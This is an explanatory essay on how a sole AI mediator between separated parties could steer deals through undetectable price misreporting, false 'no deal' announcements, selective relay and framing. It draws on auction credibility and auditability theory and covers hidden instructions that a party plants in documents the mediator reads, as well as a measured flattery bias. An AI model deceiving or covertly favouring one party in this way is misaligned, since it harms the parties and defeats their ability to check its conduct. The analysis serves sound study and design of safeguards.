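# An AI mediator that steers agreements toward its own preferences

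## What does a mediator between separated parties do, and what could an AI mediator prefer?

In mediation, a neutral third party helps others settle a dispute or reach a deal but, unlike an arbitrator, cannot impose a result. The *parties*, or *principals*, are the people, organisations or states on whose behalf the negotiation takes place. They may negotiate together, or they may never meet, in which case the mediator talks with each side privately and carries information, offers and arguments between them. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, now do parts of this work, and some propose terms of agreement themselves.

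A *sole mediator* carries all the communication between parties who have no direct channel. Only the mediator hears both sides, and neither side sees what the mediator tells the other. It can therefore move the agreement toward an outcome that it or whoever controls it prefers, against the procedure the parties agreed to. This is called *steering*, and it can happen without anyone intending it. Human go-betweens have long had the same opportunity.

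### Why parties talk through a go-between

Mediators call a private meeting with one side a *caucus*, and going back and forth between such meetings *shuttle diplomacy*. The second term dates from then US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's trips between Middle Eastern governments after the war of October 1973. States that refuse to recognise one another have few other ways to bargain. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators. Those who handle family, divorce and business disputes more often keep the sides apart, because the parties find it uncomfortable to share a room. Small-claims and workplace mediators typically hold joint sessions.

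Privacy also changes what people say. If a party reveals its bottom line in front of the other side, the other side may insist on it. Welton, Pruitt and McGillicuddy (1988), in *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, gave this as one reason why caucuses produce more information. They tested the idea at a dispute centre in western New York, where observers coded statements live during 51 hearings. In private, disputants were less hostile, gave more information and proposed more new solutions. They also praised their own case and criticised the other side more, with nobody in the room to correct them. This candour depends on secrecy. In *What privacy leads must ask before allowing generative AI*, the dispute-resolution consultant Ellen Kim calls it a key assumption of the field "that the caucus room remains a vault".

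### What the mediator gets to decide

Two California lawyers and mediators, Makoff and Grynberg, argue in *"Private Caucusing" in Civil Pretrial Mediations* that caucusing by its nature transfers power to the mediator, who controls the flow of information and much of the bargaining. They warn of manipulation by mediators who care more about getting a settlement than about a frank process. They want more joint sessions, though they accept that private ones suit cases of abuse and can bring out facts that a party would never reveal in front of the other side.

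The mediator's control consists of a few separate choices, one of which is what to pass on. Welton and colleagues point out that a mediator can convey an idea without saying whose it was, so a party can suggest a concession and withdraw it if the other side does not reciprocate. This helps the parties, but it also means the listener cannot tell whether an idea came from the other party or the mediator made it up. Honest mediators routinely practice *selective relay*, which means passing on some of what a party said while leaving out or blurring the rest.

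A mediator may also reword what the parties say to each other. One mediator whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed wanted software that would turn an insult about a missed school pick-up into a brief, friendly and firm message. Most parents would welcome that, but removing the anger may also make the objection sound weaker than the speaker meant.

A mediator's timing and terms matter most near the end of a mediation. *Private Caucuses with Mediators* (Ware, 2015) reproduces an account of a typical day with the employment mediator Lisa Klerman. She talks with each side separately about the strengths and weaknesses of each case, perhaps for several hours before anyone mentions a settlement figure. When negotiations stall, she makes a "mediator's proposal", a figure of her own that she believes both sides are most likely to accept. *Inside the Caucus* (Klerman and Klerman, 2015) analyses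 her notes on more than 400 cases. She made such a proposal in almost 90% of them, and over 99% of the cases with a proposal settled. Her overall settlement rate was a little over 94%, so only about half of the cases without a proposal can have settled.

These figures come from one mediator, who is also one of the two authors. She chose when to make a proposal, so the figures overstate how well the technique would work in a hopeless case. They still show how much an outcome can depend on a number that one person picks. On average, the cases settled much closer to the defendant's first offer than to the plaintiff's. This could reflect inflated opening demands, the merits, or the mediator's own sense of a sensible figure, and we can't tell which from averages alone.

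Welton and colleagues found that human mediators were less neutral in private caucuses, where they gave more support to the side that had brought the complaint.

### A sale between 60 and 100

A party's *reservation value* is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. The *bargaining range* is the set of terms that both parties prefer to no deal. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, measures it as the distance between the two reservation values. If that distance is negative, no deal is possible until at least one party changes its reservation value.

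Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for some item and a buyer will pay at most 100. The range runs from 60 to 100. At a price *p* the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, and the two gains always add up to 40. The parties have no direct contact. Each tells the mediator its limit, and the mediator has promised to split the difference:

(60 + 100) / 2 = 80

Each side then gains 20. If the mediator announces 90 instead, the seller gains 30 and the buyer gains 10. The buyer will still accept, because buying at 90 is better than no deal. The sale goes through and the total gain is still 40, so the settlement rate and the total benefit don't show that anything went wrong with how the gain was divided.

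Neither party can work out the right price alone. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) uses the same kind of buyer-seller problem to train and test AI negotiators. It notes that when each side's limit is private, neither knows how wide the range of prices both would accept is, or whether there is one.

The example assumes that both parties tell the mediator the truth, which real parties have some reason not to do. A buyer who claims a limit of 90 gets a price of 75. If the buyer claims 70 and the seller claims 85, the mediator sees no overlap and the parties miss a good deal. The assumption separates the mediator's conduct from that of the parties. The example also simplifies by making price the only issue. In a textbook mediation story, two people quarrel over an orange until someone finds out that one wants the pulp and the other the rind. A mediator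 that knows what both sides want can find trades of this kind, and when there are many issues to settle, it can usually choose among several good ones.

Parties have a reason to tell one mediator everything, because it does better work that way. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), AI agents traded in 30 simulated markets, either by negotiating directly or by privately accepting or rejecting trades that an AI mediator proposed. The mediator did best with complete information about both sides' values, and came close to the largest possible total gain. When it had little or only coarse information, direct negotiation did better, since the agents could learn from each other by talking. So the complete information that makes a mediator most useful also best equips it to steer the agreement. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations* presents much the same arrangement as an opportunity,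 with both sides confiding their interests to an AI "black box" while neither learns the other's limits.

### AI mediators in 2026

The systems now in use or being tested differ considerably in how much discretion they have and in whether the parties can communicate without them.

The best-known system, the AI Arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US dispute-resolution body, arbitrates rather than mediates. It handles two-party commercial and construction cases on documents alone, if both sides opt in. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, the software summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties check the summaries. It then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, neither of which the parties see. A human arbitrator reviews and revises both and issues the final decision. Each side answers the other's filings, as National Law Review's *The AI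 Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) explains, so the AI is not the only channel between them. The AI can influence the outcome through its draft, to an extent that depends on how closely the arbitrator reviews it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel noted in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the system had not yet produced its first award as of March 2026.

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a system with much less discretion. It prepares one person for a negotiation in a conversation of eight to ten minutes, asking about preferences, priorities and the other side's likely view. It has no information about the other parties, carries no offers, and is instructed not to suggest solutions. Afterwards it writes a report for a human mediator. The system could misrepresent someone to others only in this report, a risk that Bergen and Kraus raise.

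The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, has more freedom over wording. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts a set of candidate group statements, 32 for instance, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings, in effect running a simulated election. The members rank the leading statements themselves and write critiques of the winner, and the machine drafts again. Tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Within this procedure, members share opinions through the machine rather than directly with each other, so it is close to a sole channel.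 But the whole group reads and votes on the text it produces, a check that a private message to one side lacks.

Commercial products are closer to the buyer-and-seller case. Adri V2 questions each party separately, then opens the bargaining with its own settlement proposal, according to the company's January 2026 release, *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*. This gives it wide discretion, but the parties can also make each other direct offers and look at shared documents. On the platform that Resolution.inc (2026) launched in October, each side independently sets the terms it would accept, software looks for an overlap, and both must agree before anything binds them. Human mediators are available on request. This is nearly the 60/100 case, and the important design choice is which point in the overlap the software proposes.

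AI mediators can also be assertive. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes an experiment on buyer-seller disputes in which the AI generally used more of its chances to speak than human mediators did, and suggested more actions, changes to offers and trade-offs. Where the dispute left more room for mutually useful trades, sellers scored higher with the AI than with a human. More interventions can lead to better deals, but they also create more chances for any bias the mediator has to affect the result.

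### Four sources of a preference

An AI mediator's "own preferences" can mean several things, none of which requires the AI to want anything the way a person does.

The mediator may have acquired a disposition in training. Developers reward a model for certain results, and Garcia Ayala and colleagues note that increasingly capable systems often pursue goals other than the ones the reward was meant to capture. For example, a mediator rewarded for closing deals could learn to favour whichever party threatens to walk away, because offering that party a better price is the surest way to get an agreement. The buyer in the example would then pay 90 because the seller had threatened to leave.

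The mediator's operator may have given it an aim. If the company that runs the mediator takes a commission of 5% of the price, it earns 4 at a price of 80 and 4.75 at 95. The company could write a preference for high prices into the system's instructions, or keep whichever version brings in more revenue. Commissions are the simplest case. Garcia Ayala and colleagues ask whether an AI agent in a mediation should put first the values of the lead mediator, the co-mediator, the parties, the host institution or the client who pays. They conclude that any answer will leave out somebody's values.

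One of the parties may have planted the mediator's aim, for example by hiding instructions in a document the mediator reads or by paying someone with access to its settings. Human mediation has a milder version of this problem. Welton and colleagues warn that a party alone with the mediator may co-opt the mediator by impressing them with its resolve. Capture is a separate problem because a mediator captured by one side can also leak the other side's secrets.

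Finally, an AI mediator may have a consistent bias that nobody intended and that serves no goal. Bergen and Kraus found one in their first study, with 38 students preparing for a quarrel among roommates. The AI affirmed what the user had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% of human mediators' messages. Students who talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important afterwards (up 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). The groups were small and the link between flattery and hardened positions is a correlation, but a mediator that agrees with everybody could plausibly make everybody harder to reconcile. A second model checked each message before it was sent and rejected only 2.6%, because no single friendly remark looked wrong. New instructions to challenge vague answers, together with a stricter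 checker, reduced the share of affirming messages to 16.8% in a later group of 22 students.

The Habermas Machine also leaned toward one side. It weighted majority and minority views in proportion when it worked from the members' opinions, but gave the minority too much weight once it had taken in their critiques. Tessler and colleagues point out that a designer could also amplify minority voices on purpose by changing the voting rule, so a group statement that leans toward the minority could do so by accident or by design.

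The buyer who pays 90 instead of 80 loses 10 whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the operator earns a commission, the parties can demand disclosure, a flat fee and a contract that makes the operator liable. If someone planted the aim, the parties need control over what the mediator reads and who can change its settings, and perhaps a way to undo the deal at the expense of the party that cheated. If the preference came from training, the operator may be honest and the written instructions faultless, so the model needs to be retrained or replaced. An unintended tilt may need only better instructions, as it did for Bergen and Kraus, once someone has compared enough conversations to notice it. A buyer who misjudges the cause and leaves a commission-based service for one with a flat fee will still pay 90 if the preference came from training and both services run on the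 same model.

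## What can a mediator get away with when the parties cannot compare notes?

Economists have studied this question mainly through auctions. An auctioneer who takes bids by telephone is in much the same position as a sole mediator, since the auctioneer hears every bidder but the bidders cannot hear one another. *Mechanism design*, the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions, votes and trades, normally assumes that whoever administers the rules will follow them. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) dropped that assumption and asked which rules an auctioneer would still want to follow if no single bidder could tell when the auctioneer broke them.

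The question matters in practice. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an auctioneer can earn more by overstating it. One elderly customer trusted a Connecticut auctioneer and sent him bids by mail. The auctioneer admitted to charging the customer's full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was much lower. In online advertising, a trade publication has accused sellers of raising the minimum price after seeing the bids.

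### Innocent explanations and safe deviations

In Akbarpour and Li's model, whoever runs the procedure could be any kind of mediator, although they usually call it the "auctioneer". The mediator first promises to follow certain rules and then contacts the parties one at a time, in private. At each step it sends one party a message and a list of acceptable replies, and the party picks one. The mediator then either sends another message or chooses an outcome and ends the process. The rules specify whom to contact and in what order, what to say, when to stop and which outcome to choose, and a dishonest mediator can depart from any of them.

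Each party sees only a small part of this. It knows its own *type*, meaning everything private about it that matters to the deal, such as its reservation value. Its *observation* consists of the messages it exchanged with the mediator and the part of the outcome it can see. A bidder, for example, sees whether he won and what he paid, but not what anyone else paid.

An *innocent explanation* is a set of facts about the other parties under which an honest mediator would have produced exactly this observation. Someone who bids $100 in a second-price auction, wins and pays $99 has one, because another bidder might have bid $99. A *safe deviation* is a breach of the promised rules that leaves every party, taken alone, with an innocent explanation, whatever the true facts are. In symbols, let *o*ᵢ(*S*, *θ*) be what party *i* observes when the mediator behaves according to *S* and the parties' true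 types are *θ*. Let *S*\* be the promised behaviour. Then *S* is safe if, for every party *i* and every *θ*, there are some invented types *θ*′₋ᵢ for the other parties such that

*o*ᵢ(*S*, *θ*) = *o*ᵢ(*S*\*, (*θ*ᵢ, *θ*′₋ᵢ))

The party's own type *θ*ᵢ is the same on both sides of the equation because the party knows its own type. The explanations given to different parties don't have to agree. The buyer may believe something about the seller that the seller knows to be false, and the deviation is still safe as long as the two never talk.

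A procedure is *credible* if the mediator gains nothing, on average, from any safe deviation. Which deviations are safe depends only on what the parties can see, but credibility also depends on what the mediator wants.

Akbarpour and Li illustrate the idea with a middleman between one seller and one buyer. The seller names a price, the middleman passes it to the buyer, and if the buyer accepts, the sale goes through and the middleman takes a 10% commission. An obvious safe deviation is to quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference. Neither party can detect this, because the buyer sees a price that some seller might have asked for and the seller receives the price he asked for.

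A middleman can profit from a hidden markup even when it loses some sales, because a lost sale costs it only its commission, while a completed sale brings it the whole markup as well. Suppose the seller asks 60, the commission is 6, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. An honest middleman makes a sale 40% of the time and earns 2.4 on average. If it quotes the buyer 77 instead, it makes a sale only 23% of the time, but it earns the commission plus a markup of 17 on each sale, or 5.29 on average. The seller's chance of a sale falls by almost half, and he blames the lost sales on reluctant buyers.

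This trick works only if the money passes through the middleman. If the buyer paid the seller directly, the seller would receive 77 after asking for 60 and would know something was wrong. The parties' view of the outcome therefore matters as much as what the mediator tells them.

A mediator can also deviate by changing whom it asks. In another of Akbarpour and Li's examples, the mediator wants a particular outcome, but the rules tell it to question an agent who would then know that this outcome should not occur. The mediator instead questions someone else first and, if the reply suits it, ends the process without contacting the agent who would have known. If it had contacted that agent as promised and changed only the final result, the agent would have caught it. A mediator therefore has the most freedom early on, before it has told anyone something that limits what can plausibly happen next.

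The model also leaves out clock time. Parties see the order of their own messages but not how long the mediator waited between them, so a delay never counts as a breach. Real parties notice delays, but a slow answer from the other side has many innocent explanations.

### How 90 can pass for 80

These definitions apply to the earlier sale, where the seller's limit *s* is 60 and the buyer's limit *b* is 100. The promised price is (*s* + *b*)/2, or 80, but the mediator announces 90.

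The buyer knows that his own limit is 100 and can work out what the seller's limit must have been if the mediator was honest:

(*s*′ + 100)/2 = 90, so *s*′ = 80

The seller can do the same from the other side:

(60 + *b*′)/2 = 90, so *b*′ = 120

Both conclusions are false, but neither party has any evidence against its own. The same calculation works for other prices:

| Announced price | Seller's limit that explains it to the buyer | Buyer's limit that explains it to the seller |
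|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 80 |
| 80 (the promised price) | 60 | 100 |
| 90 | 80 | 120 |
| 100 | 100 | 140 |

Someone would need to know both true limits, 60 and 100, to see that they average 80 and that the mediator broke the rule. The seller also has little reason to look for the buyer's number, because the seller is getting 10 more than the rule allows.

The mediator is limited by what each party finds believable. In Akbarpour and Li's model, an explanation has to use types that the other parties could really have. Suppose everyone in the trade knows that no buyer would pay more than 120 and no seller would take less than 40. The seller can then explain any price up to (60 + 120)/2 = 90, and the buyer can explain any price down to (40 + 100)/2 = 70. The mediator can safely choose anything from 70 to 90. More generally, if *L* is the lowest believable limit for a seller and *H* is the highest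 believable limit for a buyer, the width of the safe range is

(*H* − *L*)/2 − (*b* − *s*)/2

as long as the range stays between the two true limits, since otherwise one party would refuse the deal. Here that gives 40 − 20 = 20. If it were common knowledge that sellers never go below 60 and buyers never go above 100, the width would be zero and the mediator would have to announce 80. Published prices for similar goods therefore protect the parties even if they never speak to each other. Parties to a ceasefire or an unusual lawsuit have no such prices to go by, and a mediator could safely choose almost any point in the bargaining range.

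The mediator can also falsely announce that no deal is possible. The buyer will assume that the seller wanted more than 100, and the seller that the buyer offered less than 60. Neither will know that they have lost a joint gain of 40.

Whether the mediator would do any of this depends on how it is rewarded. On a commission, it earns more at 90 than at 80, so splitting the difference is not a credible procedure. With a flat fee for each settlement, it earns the same at any price in the range, so the procedure counts as credible. But credible here means only that the mediator has no reason to cheat. Because it also has no reason to get the price right, a slight bias from some other source could tip it toward 90.

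### Why some auctions keep the auctioneer honest

Akbarpour and Li's main result, which they call a *trilemma*, is that an auction can have any two of three properties, but not all three: being static, strategy-proof and credible. An auction is *static* if the auctioneer contacts each bidder only once, as with sealed bids. It is *strategy-proof* if each bidder does best by acting on their true limit, whatever the others do. The result applies to auctions that earn the seller as much as possible and in which only the winner pays. It also assumes that bidders' limits are independent and follow the same probability distribution.

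Each pair of properties leads to a familiar type of auction. In a sealed *first-price auction* the winner pays his own bid, so the auctioneer can't misreport the price. But bidders have to bid less than their limit to make any profit, and how much less depends on guesses about their rivals. In a second-price auction they don't need to guess, since bidding their true limit is always best, but the winner has to trust the auctioneer to report the price honestly. In an *ascending auction* the price rises until only one bidder is left. Bidders can stay in until the price reaches their limit, and the auctioneer does best to follow the rules, but this takes many rounds of communication.

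The ascending auction is credible even if the auctioneer telephones each bidder separately. This is surprising, because the auctioneer could easily invent rival bids. Auction houses call these invented bids "chandelier bids", and Akbarpour and Li report that Christie's and Sotheby's may legally announce them.

The risk of losing the sale stops the auctioneer from inventing a bid. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a limit equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and the object is worth nothing to the auctioneer if it goes unsold. One bidder drops out at 80, so the other should get the object for 80. The auctioneer could invent a rival bid and ask for 85. However, the auctioneer knows only that the remaining bidder's limit is at least 80. There is a one in four chance that it is below 85, in which case the bidder quits and the object goes unsold. Asking for 85 therefore brings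 in 0.75 × 85 = 63.75 on average, less than the certain 80. Asking for 90 brings in only 45 on average.

The auctioneer is again tempted to cheat if the bidding starts too low. If the remaining bidder should pay 30, an auctioneer who invents bids up to 50 will collect 50 with probability 50/70, or about 36 on average. The auction therefore needs the right *reserve price*, the minimum at which the seller will sell, which is 50 in this example. Akbarpour and Li prove in general that the right reserve price removes the temptation. Bidders in an ascending auction do best to bid honestly against any safe deviation. If some safe deviation earned more money, the auctioneer could openly adopt it as the official rules, and bidders would behave the same way. But with the right reserve price, the original rules already earn as much as any rules can, so no safe deviation earns more.

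In this example, an honest second-price auction and an honest ascending auction would both end at 80, but the auctioneer knows more in the second-price auction when there is a chance to cheat. The auctioneer can read the winner's limit from the sealed bids and charge a little less than that, at no risk. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer never learns the winner's limit. Akbarpour and Li show that in all credible auctions, a bidder who could win without hearing from the auctioneer again already knows exactly what he would pay.

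The split-the-difference procedure looks bad by this standard. It asks both parties for their limits at the start, and that is why the mediator can announce 90 without any risk that the buyer will refuse. A mediator that only carried specific offers back and forth, and never asked for anyone's limit, would have to gamble on each false quote. Parties who withhold their limits pay for this protection, though, because a mediator that knows less finds worse trades, as in the simulated markets of *Who Should Know What?*

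Withholding their limits from the mediator may not be enough to protect the parties. The auctioneer in the example loses the whole price when a sale fails, while the middleman loses only a 10% commission and finds the gamble worthwhile. A mediation service with a small stake in each deal is closer to the middleman. Akbarpour and Li say it is an open question how their principle extends beyond auctions.

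### What only the auctioneer knows

A later result shows that credibility is easier to lose than the trilemma suggests, even in auctions. Akbarpour and Li assumed that bidders could work out the right reserve price for themselves. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) considers a seller who has private information about how much she values keeping the object, as a homeowner might. It finds that the best sealed first-price auction is then no longer credible.

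In their example, two bidders each value an object at either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7. The promised rules depend on the cost. If it is 0, the seller tells both bidders that the reserve is 1, and each bids either 1 or 5/3. If it is 0.7, she tells both that the reserve is 2, and each bids either 2 or nothing. Now suppose the cost is 0. The seller follows the rules with the first bidder and receives a bid of 5/3. If she also follows them with the second bidder, she will sell for 5/3 whatever he does. Instead, she tells the second bidder that the reserve is 2. Half the time he bids 2, and otherwise she still has the first bid to fall back on:

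½ × 5/3 + ½ × 2 ≈ 1.83, compared with 5/3 ≈ 1.67

The second bidder simply concludes that the seller's cost is 0.7. The first bidder sees nothing unusual whether he wins or loses.

This example has an easy fix, as Banchio and colleagues point out. A reserve of 2 for everyone, whatever the seller's cost, would earn just as much and would be credible. But when costs and values can lie anywhere in a continuous range, no static auction is both optimal and credible. In the optimal sealed first-price auction, for example, the seller has a profitable safe deviation with probability 1. She raises the reserve for the last bidder if an earlier bid is high, and lowers it if the earlier bids all fall short. The last bidder does not know that he is the last.

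Bidders who expect the seller to cheat will bid less, so she ends up losing money because she cannot commit to not cheating. Publicly announcing the reserve price to all the bidders would solve the problem. So would an ascending auction, which remains credible because the seller can always go back to the first bidder for a higher price. The *Dutch auction*, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, was credible in the original model but may not be in this one.

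When the seller also has private information, a bidder can attribute what it saw to that information as well as to the other bidders, so each extra unknown lets the seller cheat in more ways without being caught. An AI mediator has many private features, such as the operator's instructions and the version of the model that handled the case. Akbarpour and Li also note that when the rules include a random step, an observation has an innocent explanation if some result of that step could have produced it. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a party who receives an odd proposal has to allow for bad luck as well as for everything it doesn't know about the other side.

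### How many parties have to compare notes

Credibility concerns whether a mediator has an incentive to cheat, while a separate line of work studies how many participants would have to share what they know to catch the cheating. In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, Grigoryan and Möller (2024) start from an exact rule *φ* that turns the participants' reports *θ* into an outcome *φ*(*θ*). A deviation is any other outcome *ω*. A group of participants detects the deviation if no reports from the people outside the group could have led the rule to give every group member what they got.

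The *auditability index* is the smallest group size that guarantees that some group of at most that size can detect any deviation:

index(*φ*) = max over *θ* and *ω* ≠ *φ*(*θ*) of min { |*I*| : group *I* detects *ω* at *θ* }

The inner part finds the smallest group that could prove a particular deviation. The outer part picks the reports and the wrong outcome for which that group is largest. A low index is good because it means a few people can expose any deviation.

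In a first-price auction the index is 2. If the wrong person wins, the winner and the highest bidder can prove it by comparing their bids. If the winner pays the wrong amount, he notices himself. In a second-price auction with *N* bidders the index is *N*. Suppose there are ten bidders, the top two bids are 100 and 80, and the auctioneer charges the winner 95. Even if nine bidders pooled everything they know, they could not rule out that the tenth had bid 95. In an extension of their model that lets groups of bidders share information, Akbarpour and Li similarly find that if even one bidder keeps his bids private, the auctioneer can profit by lying about that bidder.

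School admissions show the same contrast. Under *Immediate Acceptance*, each school first considers the applicants who ranked it first and fills its seats by priority. These decisions are final. Any remaining seats go to applicants who ranked the school second, and so on. Under *Deferred Acceptance*, early decisions are provisional, so a school can later drop a student if someone with higher priority applies. Grigoryan and Möller prove in *Auditability in School Choice* that the index is 2 for Immediate Acceptance and equals the total number of applicants for Deferred Acceptance.

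The proofs show where the difference comes from. If a student is wrongly denied a seat under Immediate Acceptance, someone who got a seat at that school must have ranked it lower or had lower priority there, so those two students can detect the error by comparing notes. Under Deferred Acceptance, suppose everyone should get their first choice, but the school district swaps two students so that each gets their second. The two find that each wanted the other's seat, but the result could still be legitimate. A third student might have applied to the first student's preferred school and displaced her, so that she applied to the second student's school and displaced him. He could then have taken the seat she lost by displacing the third student, who would have gone elsewhere. To rule this out, every other student has to confirm that they made no such application.

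In both pairs, the rule that is easier to audit gives people a reason to misreport what they want, and the strategy-proof rule is hard to audit. This pattern does not always hold, because *Serial Dictatorship*, in which students choose in a fixed order from the remaining seats, is strategy-proof and also has an index of 2.

The index also affects what an outside auditor can detect. Grigoryan and Möller consider an auditor who sees only a fraction *p* of the reports and outcomes. With an index of 2, the chance of having the right pair is about *p*², so an auditor who sees half the files catches a given deviation at least a quarter of the time. With an index of *N*, an auditor who is missing even one file can't detect the worst deviations. They also note that with an index of 2, a court case would require revealing only two participants' reports.

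An index of 2 is an excellent score in a large auction, where two people out of hundreds can expose any deviation, but it is the worst possible score in a sale with only two parties. First-price and second-price auctions with two bidders both have an index of 2, and so does splitting the difference, as the price of 90 shows. The two parties can always prove a breach if they compare notes, but neither can always do so alone. An auditor of a mediation service should therefore ask for both parties' files from the same case. A thousand files from buyers alone might raise suspicion, but they would not prove that any one of those buyers paid the wrong price.

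An index of 1 would be better, because some party could then detect any breach without help. Grigoryan and Möller show that, for a yes-or-no decision whose result everyone sees, the index is 1 only if a single person's answer always determines the result. A voluntary deal cannot work that way, since both sides have to agree. It has the same form as what Grigoryan and Möller call a veto mechanism, in which the answer is yes unless somebody says no. If one party says no and the mediator announces a deal, that party knows the mediator is lying. But if the mediator announces that there is no deal when both said yes, each will think that the other refused.

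This holds even if the parties fix the price in advance, say at 80, and only have to decide whether to trade. The mediator can no longer shift the price, which removes the most profitable kind of steering, but it can still block the deal.

### When nobody knows what the mediator wants

To decide whether a procedure is credible, the parties need to know what the mediator is trying to achieve. In auctions, it is often reasonable to assume they do, since auctioneers want revenue. That assumption is much less reasonable for an AI mediator, whose preferences can come from several sources the parties cannot see. In the sale where any price from 70 to 90 is safe, a mediator on commission would choose 90 and one that favoured buyers would choose 70. A mediator with a learned bias toward round numbers might choose either.

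Akbarpour and Li offer a version of credibility with weaker assumptions. This version counts a deviation as a problem only if the deviation never leaves the mediator worse off and sometimes leaves it better off. The parties then don't need to know what the mediator believes about their limits, but they still need to know what it wants.

A procedure that protected the parties whatever the mediator's aim would have to leave the mediator no safe deviations. This is impossible for a voluntary deal between two isolated parties, because the mediator can always tell each that the other refused. Better rules can reduce the number of safe deviations and how much each one harms the parties, but they cannot eliminate them all unless the parties have another source of information.

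The auditability index depends only on the rule, the reports and the outcome, not on what the mediator wants, so it covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. Grigoryan and Möller give an example from Chicago, where the school board's inspector general audited more than 18,200 elementary-school admissions for 2016–17 and nearly 6,900 failed. Many principals did not know all the rules, which were scattered across several places. Others knew the rules and broke them, sometimes to admit their own relatives. A theory that assumed a single, deliberate aim would have missed much of this. Auditability is therefore the more useful of the two ideas for an AI mediator whose preferences are unknown.

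Its own weakness is that it shows only what the parties could prove if they shared their information, and someone still has to share it. An ascending auction would score badly if one looked only at the final price, because checking that price requires knowing when everyone else dropped out. The auction may still be safer in practice than an auditable procedure that nobody audits, because the auctioneer has no reason to cheat. When the parties know the mediator's aim, for example because it works on commission, they should choose a procedure that is credible for that aim.

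Sharing information also has drawbacks. A buyer who reveals that he would have paid 100 weakens his position in any later deal with the same seller. Either party might lie about what it told the mediator. Suppose the mediator honestly announced 80, and the buyer later claims to have given a limit of 80 rather than 100. The correct price would then seem to be (60 + 80)/2 = 70, and an honest mediator would look dishonest. The parties can rely on the comparison only if they can show what they originally reported, for example with a cryptographic seal made at the time.

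### When the promise is to use good judgement

Everything so far assumes the mediator promises to follow an exact rule, but most mediators don't. For example, nobody could have computed Lisa Klerman's proposals from the two sides' statements. A company that offers an AI mediator may promise only that it will be fair and use good judgement.

If good judgement allows any price that leaves both sides better off, then a price of 90 in the 60/100 case is not a breach. The parties could compare notes, learn each other's limits, and still have nothing to complain about except that the seller did better. The mediator might justify the price by saying that the seller had more alternatives or had already made concessions. In the model's terms, every price in the range has an innocent explanation, even for someone who knows both limits. The auditability index doesn't help either, because it measures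 how hard deviations are to detect, and the promise doesn't define what counts as one.

Exact rules can exclude useful information, though. *Observable but Not Verifiable*, a paper on financial auditing, argues that a system built on inspection and liability rewards evidence that auditors can prove, and tends to crowd out what they notice but cannot prove. Mediation depends heavily on what mediators notice but cannot prove. A mediator may realise that a seller cares more about a quick sale than a slightly higher price, even if the seller never said so. A mediator required to use only the stated limits could not act on this, and the parties could miss a better deal.

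One way to leave the mediator some judgement and still give the parties a rule they can check is to set bounds. The mediator could promise a price within 5 of the midpoint, which here means anything from 75 to 85. If the parties compared notes, they would see that a price of 90 broke the promise. The mediator could still favour one side, but by at most 5 instead of 20. Bounds are harder to write when the deal covers many issues and has no obvious midpoint.

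Another option, available only with software, is for the parties to agree that the rule is whatever a particular version of the model produces from the full record, with its instructions and random choices fixed in advance. This defines a deviation exactly, since anyone with the same inputs could run the model again and compare the results. Doing so would require both parties' confidential statements, so two isolated parties could not do it on their own. The check would catch an operator who secretly changed the instructions for one case, but not a preference that the model acquired in training. A model that always favours sellers would produce 90 again on the second run, and under this agreement 90 would be the correct price.

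## How can a mediator shape an agreement without telling a lie?

The mediator who announced 90 instead of 80 misreported the result of a formula, but many mediations don't use a formula. A mediator can also change the price without saying anything false, by choosing what to tell each party first, what to withhold, or when to share the rest.

### Framing: which number comes first

*Framing* means choosing how to present something without changing the facts. In price negotiations it often works through *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just considered. Psychologists have two main explanations for this tendency. One is that people adjust away from the number but stop as soon as they reach a figure that seems plausible. The other is that the number brings to mind facts that fit it. For example, a buyer who sees a townhouse listed at $750,000 thinks of its spacious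 backyard and oak floors, which make the price seem more reasonable.

Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants. The size of the first offer correlated with the value of the final agreement at 0.62, and the side that made the first offer did better by 0.42 standard deviations. Ambitious first offers also caused more negotiations to fail and left recipients less satisfied. In two further experiments, the second explanation accounted for the effect on counteroffers, while anger accounted for the failures and the dissatisfaction. The effects were smaller when the negotiation covered more issues.

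Parties who meet can choose whether to go first, but a sole mediator can make that choice for them. Suppose the seller would open at 95 and the buyer at 65, and both have told the mediator so. The mediator can show the buyer the 95 and ask for a response, or show the seller the 65. If the final price ends up three-tenths of the way (an invented fraction) from the midpoint of 80 to whichever figure came first, the price is 84.5 when the seller's figure comes first and 75.5 when the buyer's does, though both figures are genuine. An ambitious offer can also anger the other side, and the mediator may reduce that risk by presenting the 95 politely.

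Negotiators can defend against a first offer's influence by thinking about the other side's alternatives or reservation price. In the experiments in *First offers as anchors* (2001), this eliminated the advantage of going first. But a buyer kept apart from the seller knows little about the seller's alternatives except what the mediator has told him.

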